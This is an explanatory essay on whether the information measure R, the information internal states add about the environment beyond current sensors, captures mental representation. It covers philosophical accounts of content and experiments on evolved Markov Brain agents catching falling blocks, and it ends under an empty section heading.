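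Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. The rat hippocampus contains place cells, and the tendency of particular cells to fire together mirrors the distances between locations. They imagine an experiment that distorts these patterns so that they match a familiar maze less well. If the rat depends on the similarity, it should become worse at finding food, and larger distortions should make it worse still. Greater similarity need not always improve performance, because an extremely detailed map would take a lot of resources to build and use.

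Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the rat's success depends on how well its map matches the maze. This answers the objection that the map's structure alone is the cause. The structure alone explains how the rat moves but not whether it succeeds. If the experimenter changed the maze to fit the altered map, the rat would move differently and still find the food.

Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that structural representations are no different from detectors. Even the thermostat's strip has a matching structure, since its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 34 than to its shape at 17. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the thermostat does not need this similarity. A strip that took its shapes in a scrambled order would work equally well as long as each shape still put the furnace into the right state, whereas a scrambled map would be useless.

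They also distinguish detectors from structural representations by how each controls behavior. Someone who knows a route by heart can respond to landmarks, for example by turning left at the church. Someone who relies on satellite navigation in an unfamiliar city is guided partly by what happens inside the device, which can also plan trips that nobody takes. Detectors respond to their targets, whereas a structural representation can anticipate its target or work without it.

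Their first reply to Morgan is less convincing for the steam governor. The governor's linkage turns small changes in the angle of the arms into small changes in the valve, so scrambling the angles would ruin it unless someone rebuilt the linkage. So similarity of structure seems to matter even in some simple detectors, and the difference in control must be the main thing that separates them from maps. The remembered map meets the conditions for both similarity and control, but the governor meets only the first.

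Mutual information depends on how often values occur together, not on which values resemble each other. It therefore can't distinguish a strip with scrambled shapes from an ordinary one, since both carry exactly the same number of bits about the temperature. Likewise, a scrambled map carries as many bits about a town as an ordinary map, even if nobody can find their way with the scrambled one.

### Where content comes from

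In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea accepts both correlation and structural similarity as sources of content. He starts with a system's task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly in varied circumstances. These outcomes must also have persisted because of their past consequences, through evolution, learning or the organism's own survival, or the system must have been designed to produce them. An internal state gets its content from whichever relation to the world most directly explains how the system achieves these outcomes.

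An agent can evolve to catch a drifting block with the help of a memory bit that tracks the block's direction. The bit correlates with both the block's drift and the order of the last two camera frames. The agent succeeds because the bit matches the drift, so on Shea's account the bit represents the drift rather than the frame order. The same account explains why the agent misses when the bit and the drift don't match. This meets much of Ramsey's demand, since the content explains success and failure, though Shea is more willing than Ramsey to accept states that only correlate with something as representations.

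In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that covariation is not content, because content has conditions under which it would be true or accurate and covariation has none. If a drought leaves a tree without a ring for one year, a forester who counts the rings will get the wrong age, but the tree has made no mistake. This objection applies fully to R because R measures covariation.

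The best reply is to accept the point about covariation and appeal to function and success as well. A rat's map can be accurate or inaccurate because the rat depends on the match between map and maze, and fails when the match is poor. This gives no reason to think that the tree represents anything. Hutto and Myin can answer that natural selection favours useful responses, which need not involve anything true or false. The frog lends this answer some support, because it catches bugs whether its cells represent bugs or small moving blobs. The appeal to function and success is stronger when an animal uses one map for many purposes, because the map's accuracy then explains successes that would otherwise need separate explanations.

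### Can R detect a mistake?

As Duede points out, a misrepresentation still represents something, but badly. Marstaller and colleagues say that representations in their sense can misrepresent, whereas information in the sensors "always truthfully correlates with the environment". The claim about sensors holds for their simulated ones, which have no noise, but real sensors can be noisy. A correlation can also be perfect without being truthful in any ordinary sense.

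Suppose someone fits a mirror to the fixed camera of the agent that catches blocks. Each frame now shows the block in the wrong place, a block that drifts left appears to drift right, and the agent misses every time. The frame still carries 2 bits about the block's cell, because each true cell produces a different image. The memory bit still carries 1 bit about the direction of drift, even though it is wrong in every trial. Judged by correlation, the sensor and memory are therefore as accurate as they were before the mirror was added.

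This follows because mutual information does not change when one swaps the labels of a variable's values. A bit that is always wrong has the same R as a bit that is always right, because anyone who knew about the error could reverse it. A bit that is right half the time has an R of zero, although it is correct more often than the one that is always wrong. Measuring I(A;M|S), the information that internal states carry about actions, does not help either, because the bit fully determines the side on which the catcher lands in both the successful agent and the one with the mirror.

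A better reason to contrast sensors with memory is that a stored state can be out of date. If the block suddenly reverses, the next frame shows its actual cell, but the bit may still hold the old direction. Suppose the block reverses before one step in ten, and the bit always records the last move correctly. The bit will be wrong about the next move one time in ten, and R for that move will be 0.53 bits. R would also be 0.53 bits if the block never reversed but noise flipped the bit one time in ten, so we can't use R alone to tell faulty storage from a change in the world.

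R is an average, so one might hope to find individual errors among the terms that go into it. For a single case, the term is

log₂ [p(e|m,s) / p(e|s)]

For the bit that is right nine times in ten, this is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits when the bit is right and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits when it is wrong. The weighted average is again 0.53 bits. The negative terms match the errors here only because errors are rare. For a bit that is wrong nine times in ten, each error contributes 0.85 bits and each correct case −2.32. For a bit that is always wrong, every term is 1 bit. A negative term therefore marks an unusual combination of internal state and environment, which may or may not be a mistake.

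To identify a mistake, an investigator has to know what each value of the bit is supposed to indicate, which can be worked out from the agent's history. The controller evolved without the mirror, in a world where placing the catcher on the left worked when the bit had a certain value, so that value represents blocks drifting left. If the bit has that value while a block is drifting right, the agent has misrepresented the direction, and one such case is enough to establish this. The verdict can become unclear if evolution continues with the mirror in place. The controller may adapt until it catches every block, with each value now indicating the opposite direction, and an account based on function may not specify the generation in which the meanings changed.

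### What an information measure can test

For each condition, the table lists what information measures can contribute and what requires other evidence, such as an agent's history or an experiment that changes its internal states.

| Condition | What an information measure can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information | How strongly M varies with a chosen feature of E | Which of several correlated features M is about |
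| Stands in for something absent | Whether M adds information to the current sensors | Whether M guides behaviour or belongs to a general scheme |
| Has a use in the system | Whether actions vary with M when S is known | Whether M causes the actions, and what its function is |
| Can be wrong | How consistently M and E go together | Whether any particular state is a mistake |
| Mirrors the structure of the world | Nothing, since scrambling the values of M changes no figure | Whether relations within M match relations within E |
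| Does explanatory work | Nothing directly | Whether its content explains success and failure |

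## The measure R: what internal states know beyond the current sensors

R is the amount by which an agent's internal state M reduces the uncertainty about the environment state E that remains once the current sensor state S is known:

R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami introduced the measure in a conference paper, *Measuring representation*. The group's later work on evolved agents derives it from other quantities, and each version makes a different property easier to see.

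### Deriving R

Marstaller and colleagues start from the plain mutual information between environment and internal state, and subtract what both share with the sensors:

R = I(E;M) − I(E;M;S)

The last term, which involves all three variables, is defined as the difference between I(E;M) and I(E;M|S), so the equation holds automatically. Written out in entropies, the term is symmetric in E, M and S, so it has the same value whichever variable one conditions on. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, call it the co-information and warn that names and notation vary between papers. For example, the "interaction information" of three variables is the same number with the opposite sign.

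The other derivation uses the total correlation, which is the gap between the three separate entropies and the joint one:

C = H(E) + H(M) + H(S) − H(E,M,S)

This covers every kind of dependence among the three variables. Subtracting the information that the sensors share with the environment, and the information that they share with the internal state, leaves R:

R = C − I(S;E) − I(S;M)

To check this, replace I(S;E) with H(S) + H(E) − H(E,S), and I(S;M) with H(S) + H(M) − H(S,M). H(E) and H(M) cancel, and one H(S) remains with a minus sign:

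R = H(E,S) + H(S,M) − H(S) − H(E,M,S)

Here H(E,S) − H(S) is H(E|S), and H(E,M,S) − H(S,M) is H(E|S,M), so this form is equivalent to the definition of R. *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) recommends it for computation because it needs only four entropies, which reduces rounding error.

The definition also gives an upper limit. H(E|S,M) is an entropy and cannot be negative, so

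R ≤ H(E|S)

R reaches its upper limit, H(E|S), when the sensors and internal state together determine the environment state. If the sensors alone determine E, R is zero whatever the network contains. The same argument with E and M swapped gives R ≤ H(M|S), so R in bits cannot exceed the number of binary nodes in M. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) applies this bound to simulated agents with two hidden nodes and two motor nodes, whose capacity for representation is therefore at most 4 bits.

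A fixed camera shows the drifting block's cell but not its direction. If E consists of cell and direction, then H(E,S) is 3 bits and H(S) is 2 bits, so R can be at most 1 bit.

| Content of M | H(S,M) | H(E,M,S) | R | Three-way term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the current frame | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 0 | 2 |
| Direction, always right | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 2 − 3 = 1 | 0 |
| Direction, wrong 10 percent of the time | 3 | 3.47 | 3 + 3 − 2 − 3.47 = 0.53 | 0 |

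The copied frame shares 2 bits with the environment, and the three-way term removes both. An unreliable direction bit instead loses information through its errors, which add 0.47 bits to the joint entropy because the environment no longer fully determines the bit's value.

### Information that M carries only in combination with S

In these examples the three-way term behaves like an overlap, and subtracting it can only reduce the total. That is not always so. Let E and S be independent fair bits, and let M be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. This rule is the exclusive-or, or XOR. It allows four equally likely combinations of the three bits. Each variable has an entropy of 1 bit, each pair has 2 bits, and all three together also have 2 bits. Therefore

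I(E;M) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0

R = 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1

I(E;M;S) = 0 − 1 = −1

Neither M nor S alone gives any information about E, but together they determine it. Marstaller and colleagues illustrate R with three overlapping circles, where the region in the middle is the three-way term. The picture is misleading here because the three-way term is negative, and no region can have a negative area.

The usual name for information that two sources provide only in combination is synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. Each source has a unique part, both sources duplicate the redundant part, and only the combination supplies the synergistic part. With S and M as the sources and E as the target,

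I(E;S,M) = unique to S + unique to M + redundant + synergistic

I(E;S) = unique to S + redundant

R is the first line minus the second, so it equals the information unique to M plus the synergistic information. The three-way term is the redundant information minus the synergistic information. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) points out that this term is zero when the two are equal, even if both are large. For example, suppose E consists of two independent bits. The sensors supply the first bit and a random key, and M stores the first bit and the XOR of the second bit with the key. M then duplicates the 1 bit about E that the sensors supply and adds 1 bit that can be recovered only by combining M with the sensors, so the three-way term is zero.

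Researchers disagree about how to measure the four parts. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, reject the decomposition because it relies on a quantity that is not additive. R is I(E;S,M) − I(E;S), which needs no decomposition, so the dispute affects only how much of R one credits to M alone.

Synergy of this kind occurs in evolved networks. Bohm and colleagues evolved controllers to repeat a stream of random bits after various delays. In one successful controller, neither of two memory nodes alone carried any information about a certain output, but together they predicted it perfectly. The three-way term for the two nodes and the output was −1 bit. Bohm and colleagues compare this to a one-time pad, a cipher in which a message looks like random noise to anyone without the key.

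R includes information about E that M reveals only in combination with the current sensor state. For example, when M holds the previous camera frame and E is the block's direction, comparing that frame with the current one gives the direction. Hintze and colleagues report that the three-way term among environment, sensors and internal states is mostly negative in evolved agents. R is then larger than I(E;M), which means that conditioning on the sensors uncovers more information than it removes.

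R measures the information about E that the internal state adds when the current sensor readings are known. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018) write in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* that people often identify R with what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed". The XOR case also rules out this reading, because R is 1 bit even though the internal state alone gives no information about E.

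### Measuring R by counting

In a simulation, the investigator can observe everything that R requires. Marstaller and colleagues measured it in agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent through its task and record the sensors, the internal nodes and the environment at every time step.
2. Reduce the environment to a few chosen features.
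3. Count how often each combination of environment, internal and sensor states occurs, and divide by the number of records to get its probability. Combinations that never occur get a probability of zero.
4. Calculate the entropies from these probabilities, and R from the entropies.

Kirkpatrick illustrates the third step with an agent that lives for ten time steps. If a certain sensor state occurs in two of them, its probability is 0.2.

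The second step involves the most judgment. The block-catching task has 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions, which makes 80 trials. Each trial lasts 20 time steps, so the world can be in 1,600 states. Marstaller and colleagues did not expect an agent to tell all of these apart, and reduced them to four binary features: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the agent's left or right, whether it is small or large, and whether it is moving left or right.

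The first of these features is a problem because the sensor readings determine whether any sensor is active. If the experimenter records the feature and the sensors at the same moment, H(E|S), the upper limit on R, is zero, so R must be zero too. Kirkpatrick later dropped a feature for whether the agent was hitting or missing the block, saying that agents typically did not evolve representations of it. If it was the same feature, agents could not have evolved a representation of it as measured by R.

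Continuous node values need to be rounded before R is calculated. Marstaller and colleagues recorded each hidden node in their neural networks as 0 if its value was negative and as 1 otherwise. They argue that this does not bias R because the corrections for rounding cancel out. However, the corrections cancel exactly only when the rounding is very fine, and two categories are very coarse. If a node signalled "left" with 0.2 and "right" with 0.8, both values would be recorded as 1 and the distinction would be lost.

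Merging values of M or E can lower R but never raise it, whereas merging values of S can raise it. Suppose the controller holds a copy of the current frame, but the experimenter records only whether the block is in the left or right half of the picture. The copy then appears to add 1 bit about the block's cell, but only because the sensors were recorded too coarsely.

### R for one feature, one node or an earlier moment

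R for the whole environment and the whole network is a single number. To find out what the internal states carry information about, one can calculate R for one feature Eᵢ at a time:

I(Eᵢ;M|S)

One can also restrict it to a single node Mⱼ:

I(Eᵢ;Mⱼ|S)

Hintze and colleagues arrange the results in a table with a row for each feature and a column for each node, so readers can see, for instance, which nodes contain information about block size.

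The entries do not have to add up to the total. If ten nodes all store the block's direction, each scores 1 bit, but the whole network also scores only 1 bit. If two nodes encode the direction as an XOR, each scores zero alone, but the pair scores 1 bit. Bohm and colleagues therefore search through combinations of nodes. Eight memory nodes have 255 possible combinations, and the number roughly doubles with every extra node.

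Features can combine in the same way. An internal bit might be 1 for small blocks moving left and large blocks moving right, and 0 for the other two kinds. If all four kinds are equally common and the sensors reveal nothing, the bit carries no information about size or direction alone, but 1 bit about the two together. Testing one feature at a time would miss this information.

Finally, the internal state can carry information about the past. For an environment state k steps ago, the measure is

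I(Eₜ₋ₖ;Mₜ|Sₜ)

where t is the current time step. The drifting block again makes the difference clear. If M holds the previous frame, R for the block's current cell is zero, because the camera shows that cell. R for its previous cell is 1 bit. The current frame narrows the previous cell down to two possibilities, and M settles which one it was.

### What the choice of features hides

R covers only the features the experimenter includes in E. A low value therefore shows that the agent lacks internal information about those features, but it may still have internal information about other parts of its world.

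R can also be positive for information that is useless for the task. Kirkpatrick considers a version of the block-catching task in which blocks come in two colours that don't affect the score. An agent that stored the colour would have a positive R for it. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their four features reflect what they thought important, and that this choice certainly underestimates how much there is to discover. If all 1,600 states were equally likely, describing them fully would take about 10.6 bits, whereas four yes-or-no features can carry at most 4.

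Albantakis goes further, arguing that the information R measures is meaningful to the investigator but may mean nothing to the agent, because an outside observer has to select and categorize the features. Schossau and colleagues likewise note that one cannot measure R from inside the agent, because the calculation requires the state of the environment. This objection limits what we can conclude about meaning from a positive R, but it does not make the value arbitrary. Once the experimenter has chosen the features and trials, whether M reduces uncertainty about those features is a matter of fact.

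### How small samples inflate R

Counting tends to overstate R when there are too few records. If an internal node flips a fair coin at every step, independently of the block, its true R for the direction of drift is zero. But in any finite set of records, heads will happen to coincide with one direction slightly more often than with the other, and the calculation counts this coincidence as information. These errors do not average out, because the estimate can be above zero but never below it.

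With 100 independent records of the drifting block, the estimate for a single coin-flipping node will average about 0.03 bits. This error is small, but it grows quickly with the size of the network. Ten coin-flipping nodes have 1,024 possible patterns, so almost every pattern in the 100 records occurs only once with a given frame and therefore seems to determine the block's direction. The estimate will then be about 0.96 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit, although the memory contains only noise. Reducing the error to 0.03 bits would take about 100,000 records.

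A simple check is to shuffle the internal states among records with the same sensor state and recalculate R. Shuffling breaks any real link between M and E, so any R that remains is due to chance. Long recordings can still be misleading because the block keeps its direction throughout a trial. A thousand records from five trials contain only five independent examples of a direction.

Sampling error is a less serious problem for the simplest evolved agents. Marstaller and colleagues used deterministic logic gates and tested each agent in all 80 trials. If every trial begins with the same internal state, the counts give the exact probabilities for that set of trials, so there is no sampling error to correct. Sampling error remains a problem for noisy controllers and for networks too large to test in every situation.

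### Delays that look like memory

Even an exact value of R can be misleading. As Albantakis notes, conditioning on the sensors removes only what the agent copies from the environment at that time step. Information that entered one step earlier can still count toward R.

Suppose a controller has to switch on a lamp whenever the block is in cell 1. A signal from the camera takes one step to reach a hidden node, which passes it on to the lamp. The node is therefore on exactly when the previous frame showed cell 1. If the current frame shows cell 2 or cell 4, the block came from either cell 1 or cell 3, so the node reveals the direction of drift, which is 1 bit of information. If the current frame shows cell 1 or cell 3, the node is always off and reveals nothing. The two cases are equally common, so R for the direction is 0.5 bits.

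This controller's score comes from the delay in its wiring, although it has no use for the direction and would do its job better without the delay. The same thing can happen in Markov Brains, the small evolved networks of logic gates for which researchers developed R, because a signal that passes through several nodes takes several time steps. Schossau and colleagues regard long pathways as a possible advantage because they keep information in the network longer on its way from sensors to motors, which extends the agent's short-term memory. That may be true, but the delayed information serves as memory only if the agent uses it.

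One possible remedy is to condition on the previous frame as well as the current one. The lamp controller then scores zero, as it should. But a controller with a perfect direction bit also scores zero, because two frames already determine the direction and M adds no information. Conditioning on more of the past removes useful memory from the score along with accidental delays, which is a serious problem for networks that can read their whole history.

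Blanking the camera for two frames is a better test here. By the second blank frame, the lamp controller's hidden node holds only the first blank frame, so its R is zero. A persistent direction bit still has an R of 1 bit. A longer chain of nodes would retain information through a longer gap, so the blank period has to be longer than the delays in the network being tested.

As another safeguard, Marstaller and colleagues measured R in 100,000 random networks of each type before evolving any agents. These measurements give a baseline for how much information about the world a network carries by accident, including through its delays.

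### When the agent causes what it has information about

R is symmetric, like any mutual information, so it cannot show whether the environment influenced the internal state or the reverse.

An agent with no sensors can reach the maximum R without ever receiving information from its surroundings. Suppose it starts every trial in cell 1 of the ring of four cells and moves one cell to the right at each step, driven by an internal counter that runs repeatedly from 1 to 4. If E is the agent's own cell, H(E|S) is 2 bits because the agent has no sensors. The counter always matches the cell, so R is also 2 bits.

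In a sense the agent knows where it is, much as sailors once estimated their position from their starting point, speed and heading. But the counter matches the agent's position only if the agent moves as expected. If an experimenter moved the agent to a random cell, the counter would carry on as before and R would fall to zero. An agent that worked out its position from landmarks could correct its estimate.

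Something similar can affect the block-catching experiments. Marstaller and colleagues count the motor nodes as part of M, and internal nodes can read from the motors. The agent's own movements also affect whether the block is on its left or right. Some of the information about that feature may therefore reflect what the agent has just done.

R can mislead even for features that the agent cannot influence, such as the size of a block. Suppose the circling agent has a camera and a motionless block sits in a random cell. The camera shows only where the block is relative to the agent. Neither the picture nor the counter alone gives any information about the block's cell, but together they determine it, as in the XOR example. R for the block's cell is therefore 2 bits and the three-way term is −2, even though the block has never affected the counter.

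If the agent cannot influence a feature that varies randomly between trials, M can share information with that feature only if some of it came in through the sensors. A positive plain mutual information, I(E;M), then shows that M holds information from the sensors. A value of zero, as in this case, does not rule this out, because the agent may have stored real information in a form that can be decoded only with the current sensor states.

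Experiments can also separate the two directions of influence. Albantakis recommends putting a system into all its possible states with equal probability and observing what follows, since this distinguishes causes from correlations. Bohm and colleagues suggest checking the connections between nodes. If a set of nodes predicts a later state but no connection could carry the signal, the prediction is coincidental.

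### Predictive information and unpredicted entropy

Two related measures leave out the environment altogether and compare sensors with actions. The first is predictive information:

I(Sₜ;Aₜ₊₁)

It measures how well the sensor state at one moment predicts the action at the next. Marstaller and colleagues read a high value as a sign that the hidden nodes contribute little to the agent's behaviour. The second measure is what they call the unpredicted entropy of the actions:

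H(Aₜ₊₁|Sₜ) = H(Aₜ₊₁) − I(Sₜ;Aₜ₊₁)

This is the part of the agent's behaviour that its latest sensor state does not explain. If agents evolve to rely more on internal states, predictive information should fall and unpredicted entropy should rise.

The term "predictive information" has more than one meaning. According to *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), it originally referred to the information shared between a data stream's past and future, and other researchers then adapted it to the loop between sensors and actions. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* reserves the term for the link between a system's past and future states and calls the link between sensors and motors "sensory-motor mutual information".

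Neither measure can replace R. The table compares five agents that watch the drifting block through a fixed camera and place a catcher in the cell where they expect the block to be next. R is calculated for the direction of drift, and all values except the share of blocks are in bits.

| Agent | Blocks caught | R | Predictive information | Unpredicted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses left | Half | 0 | 2 | 0 |
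| Tosses a coin | Half | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stores the direction and uses it | All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stores the direction but always guesses left | Half | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stores the direction but alternates between left and right | Half | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that tosses a coin has the same predictive information and unpredicted entropy as the one that catches every block. From the outside, noise and memory look alike. To separate them, one can split the unpredicted entropy into two parts:

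H(Aₜ₊₁|Sₜ) = I(Aₜ₊₁;Mₜ|Sₜ) + H(Aₜ₊₁|Sₜ,Mₜ)

The first part comes from the internal state and the second from noise. In a network of deterministic gates, the second part is zero as long as M includes every node that can affect the next action, so all the unpredicted entropy comes from the internal state. This supports Marstaller and colleagues' interpretation of unpredicted entropy in their deterministic Markov Brains.

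Delays complicate these measures too. The lamp controller has an unpredicted entropy of 0.5 bits only because the lamp responds to an older frame than the one in the formula. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values can depend on the chosen delay, but they expect the trends over evolution to be the same because successive sensor readings are correlated.

The last agent in the table is the hardest to detect. It stores the direction in one internal node, while another node acts as a clock that makes it alternate between guessing left and right. Its internal state carries 1 bit about the world and accounts for 1 bit of its behaviour, as in the agent that catches every block. But the node that stores the direction isn't connected to the catcher, which the clock node controls without any information about the block.

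## R in evolved agents: experiments and results

R can be high in an agent that performs badly, so only experiments can show whether R and performance usually correlate. The main experiments use one simulated task and come from overlapping teams around Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami at Michigan State University.

### The block-catching task

Marstaller and colleagues based their task on Beer's experiment with falling circles and diamonds. The world is a grid of 20 by 20 cells whose left and right edges join. At each time step, a block moves one cell down and one cell sideways, always in the same direction. The agent, on the bottom row, can move one cell left or right or stay where it is. It has to catch small blocks (two cells wide) and avoid large ones (four cells wide). It catches a block if any part of the agent overlaps the block at the end of the trial. An agent that avoided every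 block would be right in 40 of the 80 trials.

The agent has four upward-facing sensors, two on each side of a blind spot two cells wide. Each sensor detects only whether a block is directly above it. Eight patterns can occur, and three identify the size of the block. If both inner sensors are on, the block must be large, because a small one cannot span the blind spot. If an inner sensor is the only one on, the block must be small, because a large one would also cover a second sensor. The other five patterns are ambiguous, and no single pattern shows which way the block is moving. Marstaller and colleagues report, without showing the data, that agents need memory to solve this task, so movement alone is apparently not enough.

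### Markov Brains and how they evolve

Marstaller and colleagues compared two types of controller. Both had 16 nodes: four for the sensors, two for the motors and ten internal ones.

In a Markov Brain, every node is either 0 or 1, and logic gates compute the next values. Each gate reads one to four nodes and writes to one to four, following a table that lists an output for every possible input. The table can contain probabilities, but in this experiment all gates were deterministic. A node returns to 0 at each step unless a gate sets it to 1, so a Markov Brain can retain information only if its gates keep writing it back.

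One of the evolved networks with a perfect score shows how this works. With s₀ for an outer sensor and m₄ and m₆ for two internal nodes, one of its rules is

m₆(t+1) = NOT m₄(t) AND [s₀(t) OR m₆(t)]

If the outer sensor detects a block while m₄ is 0, m₆ switches to 1. Because m₆ reads its own previous value, it stays at 1 until m₄ becomes 1 and resets it. The node is a one-bit memory of the block having passed overhead. Other rules in the same network, such as one that combines seven nodes in five alternative conditions, are much harder to interpret. Marstaller and colleagues call such designs "epistemically opaque" because one can write down every rule and still not understand the strategy.

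The other controllers were neural networks. Their gates sum weighted inputs and squeeze the result to between −1 and 1. The networks' wiring could evolve too.

A genome, which is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, encodes each network. The number pair 42, 213 marks the start of a gate, and the numbers after it specify the gate's inputs, outputs, and table or weights. This pair would rarely occur by chance, so the experimenters inserted it four times into each random starting genome of 5,000 numbers.

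Each generation had 100 networks, and all faced the same 80 trials. Each success multiplied a network's score by 1.1 and each failure divided it by 1.1, so turning one failure into a success raised the score by 21 percent. Networks reproduced in proportion to their scores, and the copies mutated. Single numbers changed at random, and stretches of 256 to 512 numbers were sometimes duplicated or deleted. Marstaller and colleagues ran this process 200 times for each type of network, for 10,000 generations. They then traced the ancestors of the most successful final agent in each run and measured R in all of them.

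### Does R rise with performance?

The baseline was 100,000 random networks of each type. The two types had similar distributions of scores and R, and high scores were very rare in both. The large differences between the types therefore arose during evolution.

| Result | Markov Brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a perfect score | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Best score out of 80 | 80 | 77 |
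| Average R | Rises, and ends higher | Rises, and ends lower |
| Correlation between R and performance across final networks | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Predictive information | Rises, then falls | Rises slightly |
| Unpredicted entropy of actions | Rises | Rises less |

The last two rows suggest that Markov Brains came to rely more on their internal states, while the actions of the neural networks remained easier to predict from their sensors. The neural networks were still improving after 10,000 generations, so they could have scored higher with more time to evolve.

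Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R increases with performance during evolution in any system, and they expect R to predict an agent's long-term success. Average R and average performance do rise together in both types, but any two quantities that rise during evolution will appear related. Genomes also tended to grow in these runs because duplications were more common than deletions, and networks with more gates may carry more information about the world whether or not it helps them. The random networks do not rule this out, since their genomes started with only four inserted gate markers.

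A stricter test compares the final networks of the 200 runs with each other. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which would be 1 if networks with higher R always performed better and 0 if R and performance showed no such tendency. The correlation is moderately strong and almost certainly not due to chance for Markov Brains, but indistinguishable from zero for neural networks. With 200 networks, the margin of error is about ±0.14, which allows at most a slight positive relationship. Marstaller and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which neural networks with fixed wiring improved while their R stayed roughly constant. Their general conclusion is therefore well supported for Markov Brains but not for neural networks.

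They suspect that neural networks have more difficulty forming memories because their gates can only add up inputs, whereas a logic gate can follow any rule. The measurement may also be partly responsible, since rounding each internal value to 0 or 1 can hide information. A general weakness of neural networks seems unlikely, because in a later experiment with a similar task, Hintze and colleagues evolved fully connected recurrent networks, and 130 of 400 runs produced a perfect agent.

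### The peak at two steps

In both types of network, R was higher for the environment state one step ago than for the current one, highest for the state two steps ago, and lower again at three steps. Marstaller and colleagues attribute this peak to the time it takes to process sensor readings. An agent needs at least two steps to work out a block's direction and then has to act soon after.

But a block's size and direction never change during a trial, so information about them should be almost the same at every lag. The peak must come mainly from the two features that change: whether any sensor is active, and whether the block is to the agent's left or right. The current sensor reading determines whether a sensor is active now, but not always whether one was active two steps ago. A signal that took two steps to pass through the gates would produce the same peak even if it were useless to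 the agent. The result shows that traces of recent events persist in these networks, but it is weak evidence of a memory suited to the task.

Marstaller and colleagues also found that R grows during an agent's lifetime as the agent observes a block. They conclude that evolution produces the capacity to represent the world, and that each agent then forms its own representations as it interacts with its surroundings.

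### Rewarding agents for R

If internal information about the world is useful, then rewarding it might speed up evolution. Schossau and colleagues tested this by giving agents a bonus for R:

score = 1.1ᴾ × (1 + R/Rₘₐₓ)

P is the agent's performance and Rₘₐₓ is the highest possible value of R. The bonus can at most double the score. If P is the number of correct decisions minus the number of wrong ones, doubling the score raises it slightly less than turning four failures into successes would, so performance still matters most.

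The bonus is meant to preserve mutations that would otherwise disappear. Suppose a mutation causes an internal node to store the block's direction, but no gate connects that node to the motors. The agent performs no better than before, and its descendants may die out by chance before a second mutation makes the connection. With the bonus, the first mutation is an advantage from the start.

Schossau and colleagues ran 128 replicates of each condition. With the bonus for R, agents improved faster and performed better on average after 10,000 generations. However, four of the seven other measures tried in place of R also helped. The largest gains came from rewarding long genomes, which have room for more gates, and from rewarding sparse wiring. Neither measure involves information about the environment. The success of the bonus is therefore not strong evidence that R captures something uniquely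 important.

Kirkpatrick replicated the gain in 800 runs of 40,000 generations. It also appeared with other block sizes, a wider blind spot and most other types of gate. Agents that evolved with the bonus were at least as good at handling unfamiliar block sizes, and significantly better in three of eight comparisons. Markov Brains that evolved with the bonus on a random 16 of the 64 possible trials per generation made 92.4 percent of decisions correctly on the full set. Without the bonus, they needed 32 trials per generation to reach a similar figure, 93.1 percent. Calculating R takes time, but the 16-trial runs with the bonus were still faster, at about 1,800 seconds compared with 2,370.

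### Why the bonus works

Kirkpatrick compared networks from 500 runs with the bonus and 500 without to see whether a different kind of network, such as one with more of the loops that retain information, could explain the bonus's effect. The runs used Markov Brains that could mix five types of gate. The networks were very similar. The proportions of gate types hardly differed, and loops through one or two nodes were about equally common. Networks that evolved with the bonus had about half a gate more on average.

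The mutations differed more clearly. Kirkpatrick recorded how every mutation along each line of descent changed R and performance. Without the bonus, mutations mainly affected performance, while with it, more of them made large changes to both R and performance. Kirkpatrick concludes that the improvement comes from evolutionary dynamics (which mutations survive and which routes evolution can take) rather than network structure.

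This fits Schossau and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. Selection for R would lead to larger changes in R along the line of descent even if those changes contributed nothing to performance. Kirkpatrick also could not confirm that the bonus preserves useful mutations that would otherwise have died out. One could test this by removing the mutations that raised only R and checking whether later improvements still worked.

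### R as a sign of competence

Schossau and colleagues say the bonus would be pointless if R were just another measure of performance. They give the example of an agent that has information about an approaching threat but does not respond to it.

Kirkpatrick found several cases in which higher R did not come with better performance. In the GP-Forest controller, a tree of mathematical operations computes the next value of each node. These controllers evolved high R without any bonus. The bonus raised their R further but had almost no effect on their performance. Recurrent neural networks did not perform better with the bonus either. The GP-Vector, a related controller that had trouble storing information, improved considerably on the block-catching task with the bonus.

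Kirkpatrick also searched for the values of R at which agents perform best. The search sorted agents into a grid by their R and by how widely they spread information over their nodes, and kept only the best performer in each cell. Mutated copies of these agents then competed for the cells that matched their values. On the block-catching task, the best cell averaged 99.66 percent correct decisions, and its agents had an R between 0.8 and 1.0 bits. Near-perfect performance therefore does not require an R close to the maximum, which is 3 bits for three yes-or-no features. Networks with very high R may be hard to reach by mutation, so the search could have missed some good ones.

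Low R is thus a more reliable sign of poor performance than high R is of good performance. On a task that requires memory, agents with too little internal information will do badly, and Schossau and colleagues report that purely reactive agents remain below the best scores. But once an agent has the information it needs for the task, more may not help. The correlation of 0.55 among Markov Brains could arise because many of the weaker networks had too little information, so it does not imply that the best networks would benefit from more.

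### How widely nodes share information

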